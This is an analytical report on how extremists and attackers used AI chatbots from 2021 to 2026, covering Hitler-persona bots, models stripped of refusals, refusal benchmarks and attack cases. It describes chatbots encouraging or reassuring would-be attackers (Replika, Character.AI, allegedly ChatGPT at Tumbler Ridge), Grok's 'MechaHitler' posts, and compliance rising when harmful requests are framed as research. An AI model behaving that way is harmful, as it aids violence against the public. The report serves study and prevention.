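So Gab's Hitler chatbot was custom-made, but the model behind it probably was not. The same is likely true of the chatbots that the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremists, described in December 2025. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports that they had names like "Fuhrer AI" and "Deep AI Adolf Hitler Chat", and that their makers had programmed them to talk like Hitler and promote his ideas. Developers can do this by giving an existing model a persona, without altering the model itself.

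FuehrerLLM, a planned language model dedicated to Nazi ideology, is the most ambitious of these projects and the least substantiated. Sarah Womer, an open-source intelligence analyst, posted about it on LinkedIn in February 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026), its makers wanted to pair the model with a gaming environment, possibly fund it with cryptocurrency so that it could survive removal from ordinary platforms, and recruit in the United States, Germany and Argentina. The article says the choice of three countries suggests deliberate organising, and calls the project a warning sign.

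Womer found an early-stage project. An X account claimed to be automated by "FuehrerAI", but a mainstream model given a persona could run an account like that, and so could a person posting by hand. Extremist forums have always contained more plans than finished projects. Still, small groups can now afford to retrain an open-weight model, so FuehrerLLM's makers could carry out at least that part of their plan if they persisted.

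### Borrowing models that others have altered

The clearest case of a violent group's leader recommending a model is that of Rinaldo Nazzaro, who founded The Base, a neo-Nazi group that Canada lists as a terrorist organisation. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports that he pointed his followers to a company's "uncensored" language model, which he had no part in making, in case they needed information from it. He said it would answer even "potentially criminal" questions, but that they shouldn't use it for that. His posts got little engagement, and 404 Media saw no evidence showing whether any neo-Nazis were using the model or what answers they were getting.

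The closest jihadist case is the supporter who in January 2026 asked an AI about blowing up Trump Tower. WYSU reports that he claimed to have used an "uncensored" model. If he ran it on his own computer, he was being more careful than he seemed, but he may have used a website. The claim comes from one anonymous person, who might have wanted to impress the people he was talking to.

The supply of such models has grown quickly. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism said in October that it had found more than 29,000 repositories on the site advertising uncensored or unprotected models. The two counts cannot be compared to measure growth, because the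 first covers a single method and the second covers anything advertised as uncensored. Both can also count the same model more than once, because people often upload it in several sizes.

The counts also don't measure extremist use. The uses NPR found include pornography and a criminal's search for help with scam calls. Schwartz and others defended legitimate uses in security research and police training. Hugging Face said it regularly removes content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's proposals could undermine open research.

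There is less evidence about image models. In the MEMRI study *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence*, Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024) write that extremists can now "develop their own engines or find loopholes" to make extremist pictures. The public version names no engine that extremists developed, only commercial products, including DALL-E, Midjourney, Sora and Suno. Hobbyists routinely retrain open image models to draw a particular character or imitate a style, so it would be surprising if no neo-Nazi had done the same. But the large campaigns of 2023 didn't require retrained models, because Bing's generator was free and its filters were easy to get around.

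### Has any terrorist organisation trained a model?

No published evidence shows that the Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Boko Haram or any other terrorist organisation has trained a model from scratch or retrained an existing one. The strongest contrary claim comes from MEMRI, which says that neo-Nazis, white supremacists and antigovernment groups are developing their own versions of AI and recruiting engineers for special projects, including breaking into banks. That claim is about loose networks, which may not find the engineers they are trying to recruit.

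Researchers have looked fairly hard for extremist use of AI. *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (Swindle, 2025) describes a 117-page MEMRI study of how jihadists use AI. *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech* searched 18 public Telegram channels, belonging to 12 violent and non-violent far-right groups in four countries, for words such as "AI", "chatbots" and "large language models" over five months in 2023 and 2024. As of October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had found no evidence of extremist groups using any of the more than 130 models it had just tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

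An organisation that trained a model to spread its ideas would want followers to use it, so it would have to announce it somewhere, and people who watch these channels every day would probably notice. The lack of evidence is therefore good reason to think that no such model was in wide use for propaganda or recruitment. It is much weaker evidence against a model that five people run on a private computer to help plan an attack, because a keyword search of public channels would miss them completely. The interviews with former Boko Haram members do cover private use, and the products the members name are commercial ones.

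Hall, the British reviewer of terrorism legislation, has said he would not be surprised to see radicalisation by chatbot start to take off. Speaking to Politico, as quoted in Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a religious obligation*, he asked why a group that can build a terrorist website wouldn't build a chatbot too. Building a persona on an open-weight model takes about as much skill as building a website. Jihadist groups may have a reason to hold back that doesn't apply to neo-Nazis who want a Hitler chatbot to insult Jews. Editors can approve everything a website publishes, but a chatbot that speaks for the caliphate makes up a new answer every time and will eventually get a point of doctrine wrong in the group's name. Jihadist groups' followers already worry about false answers on religion from chatbots that nobody mistakes for an authority.

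### What mainstream and altered models will answer

Extremists have more reason to build their own model when existing ones refuse more of their requests. Gabriel Weimann and colleagues published an early test of refusals in CTC Sentinel in January 2024. They sent five chatbots many variations of requests a terrorist might make, and got answers to about half. Those chatbots' models are long obsolete, but researchers still use much the same method of making requests and counting how many are answered.

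Swindle summarises a December 2025 test in which the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, put antisemitic and dangerous requests to 17 open models and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o did better than nearly all the open models. GPT-5, although newer, refused less often than GPT-4o (69 percent of the time, against 82 percent) and gave harmful content in 26 percent of responses, while GPT-4o gave none. One explanation the testers considered was that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give a partial, safe answer where GPT-4o would have refused. Counting refusals would then make GPT-5 look worse than it is, but this design less easily explains the harmful content.

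In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate, published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten popular chatbots. Its researchers posed as people planning violence and gave the chatbots clues, such as racist or incel vocabulary. On average the chatbots assisted in about three quarters of responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Character.AI actively encouraged violence seven times.

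Claude was the only chatbot in the study that consistently discouraged the supposed attackers, doing so in 76 percent of responses, but it refused only 49 of 72 requests, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. In one refusal, Claude pointed to a pattern in the user's earlier questions, which had moved from revenge on bullies to a map of a particular school and then to where to buy knives. Each question might have been harmless by itself, so a test of single questions cannot show whether a chatbot notices such a pattern. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes after the study, and Google and OpenAI said they had already introduced newer models.

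Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark of July 2026 does ask single questions. Its staff listed 152 ways in which someone could misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. They graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four closed. Each question was in English and came with one of three stated reasons: a harmful purpose, no purpose in particular, or research. Hadley reports these main results:

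- Around a third of responses gave usable help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what a search engine would return.
- The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent they began by refusing or warning and then supplied the content anyway.
- They complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the same request came labelled as research.
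- Two models that outsiders had stripped of their refusals complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

The figure of about a third refers to responses, although DW described it as 32 percent of requests and the ICCT study of plotters as a third of models. By a stricter measure, nine of the 27 models, coincidentally also a third, gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that the graders judged accurate and actionable. Fifteen gave at least one that went beyond what was publicly available.

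The 32 percent figure includes the two stripped models, which were tested as a worst case. If they answered as many questions as the others and all their answers were usable, they account for about seven of the 32 percentage points, and the other 25 models gave usable help in about 27 percent of responses. That is still a poor result, and Hadley is right that one question without a follow-up is an easy test to pass. A real plotter would also be more likely to claim to be a researcher than to admit wanting to kill people, so 42 percent is the more realistic of the two compliance figures.

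The models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting a gun, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about avoiding detection and planning with AI agents. The low refusal rate on knives matters less than it appears to, because people can use a knife without a chatbot's help. The low refusal rate on avoiding detection is more worrying, because many plots are discovered through small mistakes in hiding them.

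Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, closely followed by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked last. Each model answered only about 90 questions, so small differences in rank mean little. Falcon3's high rank still supports Hadley's conclusion that the split between safer and less safe models was not a split between closed and open ones, at least before anyone altered them.

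The benchmark measures uplift better than most tests because the team graded each model's answer against what a competent person would have found through equivalent web searches in a similar time. But it compares texts, not what people could do after reading them. Tech Against Terrorism wrote the questions and graded the answers, and it offers to help developers improve their safeguards, so an independent replication would be useful.

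The organisation's next run, in October 2026, covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it gave one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Under this strict definition, a model that refused hundreds of requests and answered one would fail, so "three in five" does not mean that most models usually help terrorists. The failure rate also depends on how many altered models the organisation included, because all of them failed.

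*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about three after someone had removed its refusals. The information was already in the model, and removing the refusals only made it available. The model has eight billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. A model this small contains less information than a large one and makes more mistakes, so its readiness to answer doesn't measure how good the answers are.

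Altered models can also encourage their users. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counter-terrorism research consortium, told NPR that some of these models respond enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb. He worries more about how this affects a person with no one else to talk to than about the information itself.

### Why there is little reason to build

Test results like these give extremists less reason to build their own models. A plotter can often get information from a free chatbot, and if it refuses, he can try another product or download an altered model. Training his own would cost far more and produce a less capable model. The Islamic State supporter who promoted AI to others in November 2025 did so because it was easy to use, whereas training a model is difficult.

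Even the ideological motive for building a separate chatbot is weaker than it was. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". An expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought that changes to its instructions had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. Torba called Grok's antisemitic posts "glorious" and used them to advertise Gab AI. For a short time, a mainstream product gave a far larger audience what he had built a separate site to provide. xAI then changed Grok back, which gives people like Torba a reason to want a chatbot that no outside company can correct. But Torba sells a service to the public, and someone planning an attack doesn't need a chatbot that shares his views if an ordinary one answers his questions.

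Tech Against Terrorism argues that terrorist groups "do not need to develop their own AI systems" because they can take open models, remove their safeguards and run them offline. Hadley is responding to a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin. The article argued that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that generative AI therefore offers them efficiency more than transformation. Hadley agrees about the preference but thinks an open-weight model without safeguards satisfies it almost perfectly, and adds that no company can monitor or withdraw such a model.

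His argument is sound for small models but weaker for the most capable ones. By his own account, a person can't run the largest open models at home, so a plotter has to choose between a weak model that is private and a strong one on somebody else's computer. Published estimates put the best open models less than a year behind closed ones, but models that fit on a cheap laptop lag further. A small model today may still be as good as a leading chatbot was a few years ago, and the same will be true of next year's small models.

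Better safeguards on mainstream chatbots would therefore probably not lead many extremists to train models. Some would give up, which would help considerably, since many plotters are impulsive and easily discouraged. Others would download an altered model, leaving investigators no company to ask for the conversation. So far, most of what the police and courts have learned about attackers' use of AI comes from people who hadn't downloaded an altered model.

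## Attackers and plotters who used chatbots, 2021 to 2026

Jaswant Singh Chail is the earliest attacker known to have discussed his plan with a chatbot, which he did eleven months before ChatGPT's release. On Christmas morning in 2021, when he was 19, he walked through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow, and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. This was Britain's first treason conviction since 1981, according to ITV News' *Man who took crossbow onto Windsor Castle grounds to 'kill Queen' jailed* (2023).

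### The Windsor crossbow case

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) is the best public record of what a chatbot contributed to an attack. The judge had heard six days of psychiatric evidence, and he dated Chail's purchases, internet searches and messages, so readers can see what happened before and after Chail began using the chatbot.

Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under British command fired on an unarmed Indian crowd. That spring he applied to several branches of the armed forces and to the Ministry of Defence Police, and later said he had done so to get closer to his target. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas". On 9 November he bought the crossbow. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app in which users create and talk to an artificial companion,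 and he named his companion Sarai.

Chail exchanged roughly five thousand messages with the app, according to *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026). The replies the judge described were inconsistent. When Chail said he would probably die achieving his purpose, the app answered that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked if it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. For practical preparations, he bought a ladder from Amazon and used a search engine to look up the Queen's habits at Windsor.

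The psychiatrist who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic and depressed at the time, and that this would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Chail had heard a female voice since childhood and came to believe that the voice and the app were the same person. He said the prospect of joining Sarai after death had been quite a big part of his motivation. But the judge concluded that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic (The Journal, 2023). The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence.

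Chail also credited the app, which had encouraged the attack, with stopping him. He told the police that in the castle grounds he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and that he then walked up to the officer to give himself up. This account served his interests, and it is hard to reconcile with the officer's, in which Chail repeated that he was there to kill the Queen even as he dropped the crossbow.

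Chail's motive was partly political and partly a fantasy in which he was a Sith, one of the villains of *Star Wars*. He wrote in his journal that he was an assassin, not a terrorist. The dates don't support the idea that a chatbot radicalised him, although Hall discussed the case in that connection. By the time Chail created the chatbot Sarai, he had been planning for most of a year and had owned the crossbow for three weeks. He was a lonely and very ill young man who confided in the app, and some of its replies made the plan sound acceptable.

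### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven bystanders. Within a week the police announced that he had questioned ChatGPT. He had asked about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to the CBS News report *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he asked the questions on 27 December, the day before he rented the truck.

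Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer" and said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI did not dispute the exchange, but said in a statement carried by Scripps News' *Investigators* that ChatGPT had responded with information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements can be true, because a chatbot can help someone by giving them public information.

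The sheriff's claim is still stronger than the evidence officials presented. At the same news conference, they said they were uncertain what had set off the explosion (Michigan Public, 2025). Without knowing how the device worked, they could hardly know how much of it came from ChatGPT. Livelsberger also had long military experience, including two deployments to Afghanistan, and he used goods that anyone can buy. Most of the questions police described were about shopping.

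His motive is hard to classify. He chose a hotel bearing the president-elect's name, which suggests a political message, but his six-page manifesto showed that he believed someone was following him. He had no criminal history, and neither local police nor the FBI had known of him.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 has a clearer ideological motive. The bomber, who died in the explosion, chose the clinic because he believed that people should not bring children into the world. Varga reports that he used an AI chatbot to research explosive materials and methods of detonation. He also had human help. Federal prosecutors later charged another man, who shared his beliefs, with sending him chemicals. A chatbot can't supply materials, which are usually harder for a bomb-maker to get than information.

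In the same month a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, southern Finland. According to Varga, he had used ChatGPT over six months of preparation. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that he wrote a manifesto with its help, and ASIS International reports that he used a chatbot to refine both the manifesto and his operational plan. He allegedly sent the manifesto to WhatsApp groups, filmed the stabbing on Snapchat and asked online for someone to keep the video until he was free, according to Cook's Associated Press report *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026).

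Attacking classmates with a knife takes almost no technical knowledge, so the boy is unlikely to have needed six months of advice on how to do it. The manifesto probably mattered more to him. According to Cook, he wrote in it that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". To achieve that, he needed other people to find the attack significant too, and a chatbot can help a teenager produce a document that looks serious.

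Cook also cites an EU document on nihilistic violence, according to which the boy gave no political motive, but ASIS International mentions a GNET analysis that found hallmarks of other misogynist attacks in the stabbing. Both could be right, since a boy can choose girls as victims out of hatred without having a political programme. Whether the stabbing counts as violent extremism then depends on whether misogyny counts as an ideology.

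### Cases with thinner evidence

In several other cases, the public record shows little more than that someone used AI. Varga reports that a 16-year-old in Tira, Israel, consulted a chatbot about methods of attack before trying to stab police officers, but does not say what the chatbot answered. Wells mentions a man who made an explosive device in a case involving the New York subway and said he had "used AI", which could mean anything from a long consultation to a single question.

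Police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 and suspect that an extremist ideology motivated him. They have not said which AI product he used, what he asked or whether he got an answer.

Far more detail is available about the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but nearly all of it comes from people suing OpenAI. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed one of her accounts the previous June because of conversations about gun violence, but she had opened another. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations to build a profile of her over several months, kept track of her grievances and responded with sympathy. One complaint calls it a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". Lawyers for the victims' families have an interest in presenting the chatbot as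 a partner in the crime, and no court has yet tested the claim. The sources give no ideological motive, so the shooting was mass violence but not obviously terrorism.

The most important exception to the pattern of single attackers is the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi, India, which killed several people in November 2025. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The case also falls outside the countries that most researchers study. Members of a cell can learn from one another and from people who have built bombs before, so the research alone doesn't show that ChatGPT taught them anything they used.

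### How many cases are there?

ICCT's study of October 2026 is the most careful attempt to collect such cases. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova studied whether generative AI plays a part in preparing violence, so they left out people who use it only to make or spread propaganda. They included terrorist and extremist plots, whether or not an organisation was behind them. They covered cases from January 2025 onward, concentrating on Europe and North America, though they recognised that many militants and sympathisers elsewhere also use the technology. They compared what the plotters had done with what experts had predicted.

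These rules exclude Chail because of the date and put New Delhi and Tira outside the main area of study. Palm Springs fits easily. Las Vegas and Pirkkala fit only if the researchers count a muddled manifesto and a wish for excitement as extremism.

ICCT has identified "at least eleven" plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and its analysis covers twelve. The study focuses on those two continents but is not strictly limited to them, so the twelfth plot may come from somewhere else.

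The eleven plots in 22 months average one every two months, spread over two continents. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025. The figures are not exactly comparable, because Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence and ICCT's plots include some that never became attacks. Still, known AI cases are clearly a minority of terrorism cases.

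About half of the 45 attacks in the EU failed or were foiled, with or without AI. Among the cases described above, Chail and the Montreal suspect did not come close to killing anyone, while the attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala, New Delhi and Tumbler Ridge carried out their plans. These seven cases became famous for different reasons, so they cannot show whether plotters who use chatbots fail more or less often than others, and even ICCT's twelve cases would be too few to show this.

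Militant Wire, a publication that follows extremist groups, published an earlier survey. In Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, the interest lies less in the number of cases than in what the plotters wanted. Their database covers attacks and plots of 2025 in which somebody used AI in planning, and they found three uses:

- learning, on subjects that range from avoiding detection to explosives;
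- visualising, for example by generating a picture of the planned attack;
- refining tactics in a conversation that adapts to the user's situation.

A picture of an attack that hasn't happened yet gives a plotter no information, but it may help him imagine himself doing it, or impress others. Broekaert and Webber concluded that AI use in such plots had risen notably. That is very likely true, since Hall had known of only one relevant case anywhere. But chatbots also gained users rapidly in the same period, and the police learned to look for their use. Either change would raise the count even if plotters were no keener on AI than other people their age.

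Tech Against Terrorism reports the largest total. By July 2026 its tracker contained more than 30 public cases in which AI had served as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The total is far higher than ICCT's mainly because the tracker has no regional limit and includes mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so a school shooting without a political motive can qualify.

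The 70 deaths linked to AI occurred in attacks whose perpetrators had used it, but some or all of the victims might have been killed even if the attackers had not. A few large attacks also account for much of the total. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge. If the tracker includes the attack on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, which killed 14 people, the two attacks make up nearly a third of the total.

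Some reports on terrorists' use of AI include cases that did not involve generative AI or were not terrorism. Swindle reports that MEMRI, in its study of jihadists, lists the New Orleans attack among three high-profile incidents that involved AI. But Broekaert and Clarke describe the attacker scouting the street with smart glasses, which he used to film it, and that is not a use of generative AI. DW illustrates its article on terrorists with the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California. He had asked ChatGPT for pictures of burning cities and about who is legally responsible for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. These requests might interest a prosecutor, but they are neither terrorism nor planning.

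### Why nearly all of them are individuals

Except in New Delhi, the attackers in these cases mostly planned alone, as is now typical of terrorism in the West. Europol found that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells, so a sample of plotters from Europe would be mostly individuals even if AI had no effect on how they organise. The suspects in Pirkkala, Tira and Montreal were all teenagers, and about a third of the people arrested in the EU for terrorism-related offences in 2025 were under 18.

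Someone acting alone has more use for a chatbot than a member of an armed group, who has an instructor and comrades to tell him when an idea is stupid. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, described to DW the "virtual planners" of earlier years, who used social media from conflict zones to coax strangers in other countries into carrying out attacks. He doesn't think AI has replaced them, but he sees lone actors turning to ChatGPT for some of the same support. A chatbot is available at any hour and isn't part of a network, while the planners took up the organisation's time and their messages could lead the police to the plotter.

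The public cases don't show that groups avoid chatbots, because few courts in the Sahel investigate insurgent units and publish some of what they find, as courts in Finland or Nevada do for crimes. DW reports that researchers who study the drones of JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, believe the group has used AI to help modify them. Supporters also cooperate without belonging to a formal organisation. Two analysts at Moonshot, an American organisation that counters online threats and is unrelated to the Chinese AI company of that name, saw extremists share prompts and links to conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

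### Chat logs as evidence

Six days after Livelsberger died, the police could describe the questions he had asked a chatbot and give their date. Such records are typical of mainstream chatbots, whose conversations are in plain language and are stored on the company's computers and often on the user's phone. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly include logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions, approval of their ideology or a justification for an attack.

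This makes mainstream chatbots overrepresented, relative to privately run models, in any count of cases. It also makes chatbots in general look more important than older sources of help, because a plotter who borrows a book or talks to a friend leaves much less evidence. Search histories do reach investigators, as Chail's did, but nobody keeps a tracker of plots in which the suspect used a search engine, because nearly all suspects use one. Police officers mention ChatGPT at news conferences, and journalists put it in headlines, while it is still new.

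Published totals must also undercount the plotters who used a chatbot, though nobody can say by how much. *Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Some agencies don't mention AI even when they know a plotter used it.

Logs can also, in principle, help to prevent attacks. In the sceptical CTC Sentinel article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin point out that a terrorist who uses a chatbot may give the authorities advance warning or evidence. They list this among the drawbacks that make AI less attractive to terrorists than its abilities suggest. Varga, however, argues that in nearly every case of 2025 and 2026 the counter-terrorism authorities could not have seen the AI use, because they monitor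 forums, social media and known contacts, not private conversations with chatbots.

The cases support both views at different times. Before the attacks, the authorities saw nothing. The sheriff in Las Vegas said he did not believe any agency had been able to flag Livelsberger's questions. After the attacks, the same conversations became some of the best evidence. Only the company can read them in time. It did so in the Tumbler Ridge case, but its staff did not alert the police. Varga wants companies to look for escalation over many sessions and to pass cases to the police under fixed rules. His firm developed a system that monitors conversations between people and AI for signs of radicalisation, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but that doesn't make his description of the gap wrong.

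A chat log is also easy to misread. A message may be a plan, a fantasy or an attempt to find out what the chatbot will say, and when several people share a subscription, the log may not show who typed it. Chail's messages can be taken seriously because a court considered them alongside his purchases, his journal and the evidence of three psychiatrists. Without the crossbow, they would have looked like the role-play that many people do on companion apps.

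### Would a search have done as well?

The public record allows only a rough judgement, case by case, of how a chatbot's answers to an attacker compare with a web search. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark made that comparison for its own questions, but doing the same for a real attacker would require the answers he received, which the police seldom release, and knowledge of which ones he acted on.

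| Case | What the person sought from the AI | What it gave that a search would not |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor, 2021 | Approval and company | Reassurance from a companion he believed in |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | Facts about explosives and purchases | Nothing shown |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Facts about explosives | Nothing shown |
| Pirkkala, 2025 | Help with a manifesto and a plan | Writing help over six months |
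| Tira, 2025 | Methods of attack | Nothing shown |
| New Delhi, 2025 | Research on bomb-making | Nothing shown |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Conversation about violence | Sympathy, according to lawsuits |
| Montreal, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not known |

In two of the eight cases, and allegedly in a third, AI supplied something that a search engine would not have. None of it was technical information. No attacker is publicly known to have learned a fact about weapons or targets from a chatbot that he could not have found himself.

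"Nothing shown" in the table does not rule out uplift. In the three cases that involved explosives, the person asked for the kind of help that would matter, and someone may hold logs that would change the table. *Guardrails Under Test* counts it as uplift if a person could not have reached the outcome as quickly or as reliably without the model, so saving time can qualify. Livelsberger asked his questions five days before the explosion, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions is quicker than a series of searches. It is doubtful that the time saved made any difference to a Special Forces soldier, but it could matter more to a teenager who would otherwise have given up.

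The table is consistent with the view of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin that AI has made plotters more efficient without giving them new abilities. A plotter may also overrate the help he is getting. Glazzard and colleagues call a tool that appears to offer something it doesn't a "false affordance". Fluent instructions that fail in practice would be an example.

Hadley thinks this framing is mistaken because it looks for one decisive piece of information. He told DW that having "a bomb-making coach" is different from finding a bomb-making manual. In his view, a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still sharpen the reasons for choosing a target, remove a doubt or simply treat the project as serious, and these small effects add up over a long conversation. Varga goes further and describes the chatbot as an environment that can reshape what a person believes. He lists five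 ways this might happen, including chatbots' tendency to agree with their users and a gradual shift in which each extreme statement becomes the starting point for the next. He acknowledges that some of the five extend established ideas about radicalisation to AI, and that the cases don't prove a single causal path.

Only Chail's messages provide a dated record for checking the idea that encouragement accumulates, and they partly support it. The app told him that he wasn't delusional, and on 22 December it reassured him about going early. But it also told him that he should live, and he already had the intention it is supposed to have strengthened. Emily Klein of Moonshot thinks AI can speed up a person's progress towards violence by validating grievances, but says there isn't necessarily evidence that it is causing more people to become terrorists.

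Dass expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but does not expect AI to make attacks more numerous or more successful. The cases so far fit that view, since they are consistent with plotters taking up chatbots as everyone else has. If he is right, trackers will record more cases whether or not the threat grows. A better sign of change would be an attacker with no training, accomplice or manual succeeding at something that people in that position have usually failed to do.

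## What AI companies and regulators have disclosed, 2024 to 2026

Google received 258 user reports of suspected dangerous content made with Gemini in the eleven months to the end of February 2024, but it is unclear how many involved terrorism. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), published that March by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, described all 258 as reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material. The regulator issued a correction in July, saying the reports also covered other kinds of dangerous content.

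### The 258 reports about Gemini

On 18 March 2024 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, issued a legal notice requiring Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X Corp to explain what they did about terrorist material on their services. Google answered in May. A table in eSafety's full report listed 258 reports, with a note that Google had reviewed them under Gemini's "Dangerous Content" policies, which include terrorist content. eSafety's summary left out the note and presented all 258 as reports of terrorism.

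Google asked for a correction on 9 May 2025. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) gives new wording, which makes clear that the policies cover more than terrorist content. Because eSafety cannot simply rewrite a report it has published under the Online Safety Act, it left the old sentence in the original report and added a footnote.

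If Google filed every complaint about terrorist material under these policies, it received at most 258 such complaints, and may have received none. Google told eSafety that it could not confirm how many of the reports concerned such material.

Even an exact count of complaints would reveal little about extremists. Chatbot conversations are normally private, so the person who complains about an answer is usually the person who received it. An extremist who gets what he wants from Gemini has no reason to report it. Complaints are more likely to come from users shocked by an answer or people testing what the chatbot will do.

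Like Google, Reddit and WhatsApp did not keep records in the form the regulator asked for. Reddit said it could not separate user reports of terrorist material from reports of other violence or hate. WhatsApp had no option for reporting terrorism specifically.

### OpenAI's threat reports

ChatGPT appears in more of the known plots than any other chatbot. Its maker, OpenAI, has published reports on misuse since February 2024, when it described hackers affiliated with governments. By October 2024 it had stopped more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks", according to its report *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). A year later the total since February 2024 had passed 40. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds of abuse as scams, hacking, covert influence operations, and attempts by authoritarian regimes to control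 their populations or coerce other states.

The first total counts networks that OpenAI disrupted, while the second counts networks it "disrupted and reported", so the second also depends on what the company chose to publish. Six people signed the October 2025 update, and a team of that size can write up only so many cases. A total that grows by about 20 a year may therefore reflect the team's capacity more than the amount of misuse.

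Most of the disclosed cases have involved governments and criminals. In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In June OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two influence operations of Chinese origin. One posed as ordinary Americans complaining that data centres were raising their electricity bills.

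The next reports were similar, and none of the actors they described was a terrorist group. In August OpenAI exposed a Russian operation behind a supposed expert institute in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). In September it reported an attempt to copy its models' reasoning. On 8 October it described one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russian one ran a fake research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

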